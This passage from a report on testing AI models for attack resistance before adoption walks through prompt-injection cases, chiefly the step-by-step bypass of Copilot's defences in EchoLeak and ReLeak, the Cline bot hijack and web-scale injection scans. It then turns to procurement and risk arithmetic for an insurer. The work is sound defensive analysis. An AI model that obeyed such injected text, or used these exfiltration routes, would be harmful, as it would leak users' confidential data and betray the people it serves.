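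OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's competition, using scenarios that were not part of its training. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers beat it in 13%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts for either, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, because OpenAI didn't train its released models against GPT-Red's predecessors until GPT-5.3.

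GPT-Red's next target was a live agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see every tool call the agent made. It then used its best attacks on the real agent and achieved all three goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

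This shows that an attack rehearsed on a good simulation can work on the real system, at least when the attacker is very strong. It involved only one agent, so it doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI does not name the model the agent ran on. Few outsiders could see the tool calls of a copy of the insurer's agent, though they could rent the same model and guess at the rest. The choice of model may have mattered less than the pricing rules. The system allowed prices as low as $0.50, so a minimum based on each item's cost would have blocked two of the three goals however the model behaved.

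A public challenge had the opposite result. Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, set up an assistant using the agent program OpenClaw and the model Claude Opus 4.6. He gave it an email address and invited strangers to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. By June 2026, about 6,000 attempts had failed, according to Willison (2026).

Those attempts were far from independent, so we can't use the rule of three, which would otherwise put the success rate below 0.05%. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), an account of the first 4,000 emails, reports that the agent started skipping emails as probable injections after a few hundred attacks. Around the 500th, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Most senders tried a single message rather than a conversation, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker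 who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous.

The task was also unusually easy to defend. The agent's instructions named the secret file and prohibited revealing its contents, which the agent had no legitimate reason to send to anyone. The insurer's agent has to send claim details to some people and not to others, which is much harder to write as one rule. When Wei and colleagues tested the same agent program with a smaller Claude model and a wider range of goals and entry points, 40.0% of attacks succeeded.

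The senders did cause other kinds of harm. The flood of email led Google to suspend the assistant's account for three days, and reading the emails had cost about $500 by June. For a claims service, a three-day outage would be a serious failure even if no data leaked.

Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training has made injection much harder. He still advises against any system where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out a more sophisticated attack. His reading seems right for both tests. A strong model with clear instructions can withstand many casual attackers, but neither test shows how a well-defended agent would fare against something like GPT-Red.

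### EchoLeak and its successors

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow its hidden instructions, and leak confidential data without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences:

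1. A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it overlooked one of the standard ways of writing a link.
3. The attacker used that kind of link for an image, with the stolen data in its address. Copilot's interface loads images automatically, so the employee did not have to click.
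4. A list of approved sites should have stopped the interface from contacting the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and this service passed the data on.

The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

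The model was one of several parts that failed. A more resistant model might have ignored this email, but an attacker could have kept trying other wordings. Closing the Teams route blocks this automatic leak however the email is worded. Willison (2025) attributes the flaw to the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and says researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products.

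Similar flaws appeared in the same product in 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported an attack chain called CoSnitch, which used malicious links and instructions planted in Copilot's memory. On 3 December, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks, together called ReLeak. These again needed only an email, which the victim didn't have to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data could get out: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code was supposed to run in a sandbox with no outside connections, but the sandbox failed to block them.

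In the image attack, the data reached the attacker through Microsoft's search engine Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). A trusted Microsoft service had again relayed stolen data, about a year and a half after the EchoLeak fix. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security services and benefits from that view, but Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

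A company that uses a finished product like Copilot can't fix such flaws itself, but it can ask the supplier which services the product may contact and whether an administrator can stop the assistant from reading email from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added such a restriction after EchoLeak. Blocking outside email would make Copilot less useful, but it would remove the route that both EchoLeak and ReLeak used.

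### An attack that reached users

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used a bot running on Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on its public project page. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published details of a flaw that could be used to hijack the bot. Eight days later, an unknown person used the flaw to release an unauthorised version of Cline's software, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). For eight hours, any developer who updated Cline also received OpenClaw, which they had not asked for.

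The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes how the attacker used an injection to take control of the sorting bot, then tampered with stored files that Cline's automated processes reused to obtain the credentials for publishing software. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the stolen credentials the same day. The company described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that users' data had leaked. An attacker with worse intentions could have sent password-stealing software the same way.

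The model failed here too, because it obeyed a stranger's text, but the damage came from the bot's permissions. The bot only had to label problem reports, so it should have had no route to the credentials for releasing software. Without that route, the attacker could have done little more than mislabel some reports. A more resistant model would have made this attack less likely but left the route open. Cline also failed at ordinary security, because a working credential was still exposed eight days after the public disclosure.

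### Flaws the model could not prevent

In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could control Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button, but it did not check whether the click came from the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

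The model received what looked like a genuine request from its user, so its resistance to injection was irrelevant. Anthropic's browser tests would not have revealed this flaw because they used injections hidden in web content. In a similar case, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a weakness shared by coding agents from four companies. An adopter could not have avoided it by switching between these products.

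A case from early December 2026 is different, because the model may have been the main defence. A developer was using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to return instructions for the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the agent was told to provide its current task, the instructions it was working under, the user's login name and the computer's public internet address. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the instructions, called them a measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop.

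The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. An agent that complied would have been answering a legitimate service it had good reason to contact, so a list of approved addresses might not have stopped it. Few adopters would have listed their own cloud provider as a possible attacker. For the insurer, the equivalent might be a company that supplies vehicle records, whose replies the agent would read every day.

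These cases are a poor guide to how often each part of a system fails, because security firms choose what to investigate and publish. They do show that the choice of model can make a large difference to some attacks and none to others. In the EchoLeak and Cline cases, a better model would have made the attack less likely to succeed, while a change to the software or permissions would have blocked the attack route altogether.

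### Injected instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, then checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

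An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across such a page about once every four months. The injections tend to stay online. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in that copy.

Results from two search engines for internet-connected devices brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table groups them by their writers' apparent aims, and some injections count under more than one.

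| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the writers seem to be website owners who want to keep AI systems away or disrupt them. Owners wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl themselves. The most common template tells the AI to return a list of random numbers. Only 13 injections were written to steal data, but 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and 48 promoted job applicants, like the hidden line in the CV.

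The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, in four formats. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open-weight models and 0.6% for closed models. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

Models also followed injected instructions more often when the software gave them a page as plain text (3.9% of the time) than when it gave them the page's code (1.1%), probably because the code shows that the text is hidden from human readers. An adopter could pass on only the text that a person would see, since 87% of the injections were invisible. Attackers could respond by writing visible text, but users and site owners might then notice it.

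Google reached similar conclusions from a scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI search results, and efforts to keep AI systems out. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and attackers had apparently not adopted the methods researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

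Both scans searched for well-known phrases, which finds clumsy injections but misses carefully worded ones such as the EchoLeak email, so the results were likely to look unskilled. Neither scan covers email, private documents or pages behind a login, and a website can hide an injection from the archive by showing it only to AI agents. The figure of eight pages per million is therefore a minimum.

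Security companies that monitor live traffic report somewhat more serious activity. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research team described 22 techniques that attackers were using on live websites, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

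The security firm Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. That is possible, but shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study. Most of those injections came from website owners, who may have copied one another. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

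### Why tests can overstate the risk

Testers usually have much more information than a real attacker, as GPT-Red and the participants in Gray Swan's competition did. An attacker who emails the insurer may even have to guess whether an agent reads the email.

Retrying is also easier in a test, where an automated attacker can make hundreds of attempts, see each result immediately and improve the next one. In real use, an attacker who gets no reply can't tell whether the agent ignored the text, a filter removed it or an employee is investigating. The insurer has less of this protection because its agent replies to people who write to it.

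Few tests include anyone who might notice an attack and stop it. In the email challenge, the agent recorded unusual activity, and Google's automatic systems reacted to the volume of messages. The insurer could block a sender after several suspicious emails, though a fraudster can use many addresses.

Finally, testers try to break the system, whereas most people who write to an insurer only want their claim paid. The insurer can't tell from a success rate of 2% per attempt how many attempts to expect.

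### Why tests can understate it

Tests cover the entry points their designers thought of. Nobody testing a model's resistance to attacks from web pages would have found the fake click in Claude for Chrome, and few would have included hostile replies from a cloud provider. New entry points appear as developers add features. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes attacks through AGENTS.md, a file in which software projects leave directions for coding agents.

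Real attackers can also put more effort into a valuable target than a tester puts into one scenario. A competition participant stops when the prize money runs out, but a fraud ring that could redirect large claim payments might work on the insurer's agent for months. Once a method becomes public, others can use it quickly. At Cline, the attack came eight days after the disclosure.

Some successful attacks probably go undetected. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, which worked every time in the researchers' tests. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computers and network might have recorded nothing. If a supplier knows of no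 exploitation, that is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than it would be for an ordinary software flaw.

The number of attacks can matter more than any of this. Suppose the insurer receives 500,000 emails a year, one in 100,000 contains an injection written for agents like its own, and each injection has an independent 2% chance of success. The insurer would face five attempts a year and a roughly 10% chance that at least one works. Now suppose it switches to a model that reduces each injection's chance of success to 0.1%, but a fraud ring sends it 1,000 emails containing injections. The chance of at least one success is then 63%. The insurer's risk depends mainly on whether anyone decides to target it, and it can't learn that from surveys of the public web.

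## How organisations carry out the assessment and decide

AI laws and standards leave most adopters free to decide how thoroughly to test a model before using it. The strictest duties fall on developers, most guidance for adopters is voluntary, and none of the main documents sets a maximum attack success rate. The insurer must also follow data-protection law and its financial regulators' rules on suppliers, but these apply to any software it buys.

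### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves its main security requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates loan applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, this includes measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but it also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's outputs, such as an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV.

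These requirements bind the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. An employer that buys a finished CV sorter is a "deployer", whose main duties are to follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the employer builds its own CV sorter on a hosted model, it becomes the provider and must meet Article 15 itself. Providers must also state in the instructions what level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested, so a deployer will eventually be able to demand it.

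For now it can't. The EU has postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private company buys a CV sorter in early 2027, that system may therefore never have to meet Article 15.

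Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. An adopter worried about attacks might object that it requires too little, but the delay means both have to wait.

The insurer can't rely on Article 15 in any case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not motor claims. The insurer can still use guidance written for high-risk systems, such as the *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. It has separate advice for providers and deployers and a self-assessment questionnaire.

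### Codes, standards and procurement rules

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives adopters more guidance. It uses the term "system operator" for an organisation that puts a model into use. The table shows the provisions most relevant to choosing a model.

| Stage | System operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Assess outside providers and components for risks specific to AI | Document the system's design and make this available |
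| Testing | Re-run evaluations on released models and test before deployment | Test before release and share the findings |
| Known weaknesses | Include them in the threat model and tell users | Tell operators about threats that the developer can't resolve |
| Poor documentation | Justify the choice in writing and add controls | |
| Permissions | Grant only what the system needs | The same |
| New versions | Tell users before updating | Retest after major updates and offer versioned APIs and previews |

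The code requires operators to re-run evaluations ("shall") but only recommends that developers share their findings ("should"), so an adopter following the code may have to test without the developer's results.

The UK government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2026) announced the resulting standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Like the code, it has 13 principles covering five stages from design to disposal. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies still don't have to follow EN 304 223 unless a law or contract requires it. A companion document explains how to assess conformance, so an adopter can ask a supplier for an assessment instead of a general statement that it follows the standard.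 The assessment would mostly show that the supplier has sound procedures and wouldn't measure how often attacks succeed.

In the United States, much of NIST's guidance is still in draft. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft, by Hamin (2026), has a new index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST notes on its website that US agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", so readers searching for these documents may need to use those terms.

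NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for particular uses of AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists separate volumes for organisations that use predictive models, generative models and agents, and another for developers. NIST plans to finish the volumes in 2027. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* explains that these controls are adapted from an existing NIST catalogue. US federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, but it is optional for private companies.

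Public bodies often have extra rules for buying AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to seek contract terms that allow continued testing and require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Such rules bind the buyer and affect the developer only through the contract. A private company can copy the clauses, though it may not have a government's bargaining power.

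### How many organisations assess security

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a survey in which 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them only once, and about a third had no process.

These figures probably make practice look better than it is. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the sample as 804 executives, academics, officials and others from 92 countries, who may be more interested in security than most. An organisation could also count as having a process if it only sends suppliers a questionnaire. Few adopters publish an account of a whole assessment. Verint's account of replacing its question-answering model is unusually detailed, but it includes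 no test of resistance to attack.

### From many candidates to a shortlist

A workable assessment has six steps:

1. Screen the candidates using published evidence.
2. Question the suppliers of those that remain.
3. Set a pass mark.
4. Test the shortlist inside a copy of the intended system.
5. Record the remaining risks and who accepted them.
6. Retest whenever the model or the system changes.

Published evidence is most useful for ruling out candidates that did much worse than others on a relevant test. It can't reliably separate the rest, because rankings often change with the entry point or the attacker's goal. The insurer might therefore keep two or three candidates from different developers. It should focus mainly on results for attacks in emails and tool outputs, and ignore small differences.

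Organisations should ask suppliers about what the published results leave out. For the email agent, the insurer would ask for attack success rates by scenario, the number of distinct attack methods, and whether the attackers adapted to this model. It would also ask which safeguards were running during the tests and whether the insurer would get the same ones. For the photograph classifier, it would ask where the training photographs came from, who labelled them, and who else can obtain the model.

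A supplier may refuse to answer or not know. The UK code allows an operator to choose a poorly documented model if it explains why, for example because there was no other supplier. This rule is sensible for the insurer too, because someone who has to write down a reason may realise that it is weak.

### Testing in a copy of the system

The insurer should build a copy of the email agent with the instructions, tools, filters and reasoning settings it plans to use. The copy would contain invented claims and send its emails to a test mailbox. Ordinary software can then check whether an attack changed a payment or sent a file to the wrong person. The UK code recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

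Testers should run the same set of attacks on every candidate. They should then spend equal time adapting attacks to each one, because an attack developed on one model can make closely related models look unfairly weak. The test should also include genuine-looking claims, to check that the agent still does its job.

The insurer should choose its pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise staff who prefer a candidate may decide that the attacks it failed were unrealistic. The mark should also suit the size of the test. The table shows how often two candidates would pass a test of 150 different attacks if each attack succeeded independently, with a probability of 0.2% against one candidate and 3.1% against the other.

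| Pass mark | Candidate at 0.2% passes | Candidate at 3.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| No successful attacks | 74% | 1% |
| At most one | 96% | 5% |
| At most two | Over 99% | 15% |

Allowing one successful attack seems the best choice here, because allowing none would reject the better candidate about a quarter of the time. A much smaller test would be of little use, because with only 30 attacks the weaker candidate would have a 39% chance of resisting all of them. The 150 attacks must also differ in method and situation.

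A model that passes still carries some risk. The insurer should write down which attacks succeeded, which it didn't test, the worst the agent could do, and which manager accepted the remaining risk. It should also state what would trigger a new assessment, such as giving the agent another tool. The UK code requires operators to repeat their risk assessment when they add or change a setting.

Organisations should repeat the full test for each new model version. Between versions, running a small set of attacks every week can reveal a sudden change in a hosted model. If 30 attacks that normally fail each began to succeed 10% of the time, a single run would have a 96% chance of at least one success. At a 2% success rate, the chance would be 45%, so the insurer might need several weeks to notice.

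### What the open tools test

The free scanner garak, maintained by NVIDIA, can automate part of the assessment. It sends a model large sets of prepared prompts, including known jailbreaks, encoded requests, injections and attempts to extract training data, and scores the replies. An organisation can run it on several candidates in a day, which makes it useful for finding an unusually weak one.

However, most of garak's prompts are fixed and public, so a developer may have trained its model to resist them. The scanner also mainly evaluates text. If the insurer's agent wrote a polite reply and changed a bank account, garak wouldn't detect the change unless someone had connected it to the claims system and written a test for such changes.

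PyRIT is a Microsoft toolkit that testers use to build their own attacks. They choose a goal and a target, and the software can translate or encode the prompts, or have another model revise them over several turns. It can also hide an injection in a document that the target will read. This makes PyRIT better suited to testing the copy of the claims system, but the result depends on the testers' skill, because they will miss attacks they don't think of, such as one in an email from a garage.

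Neither tool checks a model's weights for backdoors or replaces AutoAttack for testing image classifiers. Both would also miss a flaw like the faked click in Claude for Chrome, so the insurer still needs an ordinary security test of the software around the model.

### Contract terms

An adopter can get more from its assessment if the contract includes these terms:

- **Version pinning:** the provider keeps serving a named version until a stated date.
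- **Notice of changes:** the provider gives warning before it changes the model, its safeguards or its default settings, with enough time to rerun the tests.
- **Permission to test:** the adopter may attack its own system, including with jailbreaks, and keep the results.
- **Evidence:** the provider shares its test results and any weaknesses it hasn't resolved.
- **Incidents:** the provider reports attacks that may affect the adopter and keeps the logs needed to investigate them.

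Version pinning that covers only the weights still lets the provider change the classifiers around the model, so the notice term should mention safeguards. Permission to test matters because a provider's standard terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and its automatic systems may suspend an account that sends hundreds of hostile prompts.

A medium-sized insurer probably can't negotiate all this with a large AI company, but it can compare the standard terms, including how much notice each provider gives before withdrawing a model. It has more influence over the small supplier of the photograph classifier. It should also ask that supplier for a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The UK code requires developers to supply these hashes.

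### The insurer's email agent

Suppose the insurer is choosing between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 20 people a year send it emails designed to hijack its agent. In Anthropic's test on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20%. Nobody measured these rates on a claims system, so they are only a starting point.

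If each sender tries once, the insurer should expect 0.04 compromises a year with Opus 5 and 0.62 with Sol. If each tries 15 times, it should expect 0.4 with Opus 5 and 4 with Sol. The next table shows the results for different numbers of senders.

| Hostile senders a year | Opus 5, one try | Sol, one try | Opus 5, 15 tries | Sol, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
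| 20 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 4 | 40 |

Enough persistent attackers can cancel out the better model's advantage. With 200 persistent senders, Opus 5 would suffer as many compromises as Sol would with 20.

The rates are just as uncertain. Real attackers know less about the agent than the benchmark's attackers did, so the true rates could be much lower. At a tenth of the benchmark's rates, 20 persistent senders would cause 0.04 compromises with Opus 5 and 0.4 with Sol. But the rates could also be higher, because sending email takes little effort and some senders would try hundreds of times. At three times the benchmark's rates, the figures would be 1.2 and 12.

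The ratio between the two models' attack success rates could also change. It falls from about 15 for one try to ten within 15 tries, and could fall further with more tries. When Gong and colleagues tested attacks that aimed for a plausible wrong result, 7.5% succeeded against Opus 5 within three tries and 32.4% against Sol. With 20 senders, that would mean 1.5 and 6.5 wrong results, a ratio of just over four. Sol ran without step-by-step reasoning in that test, so its rate might differ in the insurer's system.

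### Switching models or removing the power to pay

Security specialists disagree about how much weight to give such ratios. David C and Willison would start with the design of the system, because a model that can't be made fully resistant should not have the power to do serious harm, whichever model it is. Others argue that differences of tenfold or more are too large to treat as secondary, and that FAR.AI's leaderboard is useful only if buyers act on them.

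This example assumes that all 20 senders try 15 times to get a false payment and that each success costs £5,000. The insurer could let the agent make payments on its own or have it only prepare them for an employee to approve. The table shows the expected number of false payments a year.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays on its own | 0.4 | 4 |
| An employee approves payments and stops 13.6% of the false ones | 0.35 | 3.5 |
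| An employee phones the claimant about any new bank account and stops 95% | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The 13.6% is the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent. If the insurer's staff were no more careful, taking away the agent's power to pay would stop few false payments. For Sol with human approval to beat Opus 5 without it, staff would have to stop more than 90% of them. Calling a number already on file might do that (the 95% is an assumption), but a quick click on "approve" probably wouldn't.

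Switching from Sol to Opus 5 saves £18,000 a year if the agent pays on its own, but only £900 once the insurer has introduced the telephone check. This supports the view that model choice matters little compared with design. However, the value of the check also depends on the model, since it saves £19,000 a year with Sol and only £1,900 with Opus 5. If 4,000 claimants a year give a new account and each call takes 12 minutes at £20 an hour, the check costs £16,000 a year. It would pay for itself with about 17 persistent senders a year if the insurer used Sol, but only with about 170 if it used Opus 5. If the two models cost about the same to run, switching is the cheaper first step.

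The check has advantages that this calculation leaves out. It still works if the benchmark's rates are wrong or a new version of the model is weaker. It also stops an ordinary fraudster who forges a garage's email and never manipulates the model. The insurer can't know whether it will face two hostile senders next year or 200, and the check limits its losses either way.

The choice of model matters more for harms that the check doesn't cover. An injection could still make the agent send one claimant's medical report to another. The insurer can prevent this with software that lets the agent open only the sender's own claim, once the sender has proved who they are. It is much harder to write a rule against a misleading summary or a repair estimate that is £200 too high. An employee is also less likely to notice these errors, so the main protection is the model's own resistance to injection.

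Both views seem partly right. The system's design should determine which actions the agent can take, because a tenfold reduction in risk isn't enough when an attacker can try hundreds of times. Among models that can do the job, the insurer should normally choose one with a tenfold lower risk if its own test also shows that difference.

On these figures, the insurer should choose Opus 5 if it passes the test in the copy of the claims system. The agent should read emails, draft replies and suggest changes to the record, with access only to the sender's claim. It should not be able to pay claims or change bank details. If Opus 5 failed the test and Sol passed, the insurer should trust its own result over the benchmark and could use Sol with the same restrictions.

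### The photograph classifier

The insurer has to decide whether to let the classifier approve payments at all. Suppose the insurer receives 12,000 claims a year for less than £2,000, and an employee needs five minutes to look at each set of photographs. At £20 an hour, automatic payment would save £20,000 a year. Ten frauds of just under £2,000 each that an employee would have caught would cancel almost all of the saving.

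Ten claims out of 12,000 is few enough that a single successful trick could produce them all. The fraudster might succeed with a real photograph of somebody else's damaged car, without needing an adversarial example. A classifier with better robust accuracy would therefore do little to change the decision. A multimodal language model wouldn't change it much either, and it would be vulnerable to both altered photographs and written instructions.

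Random inspections would help against all these methods. If an employee examined one automatic payment in 20, someone who filed 20 false claims would have a 64% chance of at least one inspection, compared with only 14% for someone who filed three. Inspections would therefore deter organised fraud better than occasional cheating. A lower limit would also help. At £500 a claim, it would take 40 frauds to cost £20,000, but fewer claims would qualify and the saving would be smaller.

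For now, the insurer should not use the classifier for automatic payments. It could still buy the classifier to sort claims, so that employees spend less time on clear cases and more on doubtful ones. An employee would approve every payment, so a hidden backdoor or an altered photograph could do much less damage. Even for this limited use, the supplier should provide a hash for each file, a record of the training data, and the weights in a format that can't run code.

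After six months, the insurer would have its own figures for how often employees overruled the classifier and how many frauds they caught. If the figures were good, it could try paying claims below £500 automatically, while checking where each photograph came from, carrying out random inspections and preventing an immediate second attempt after a rejection.
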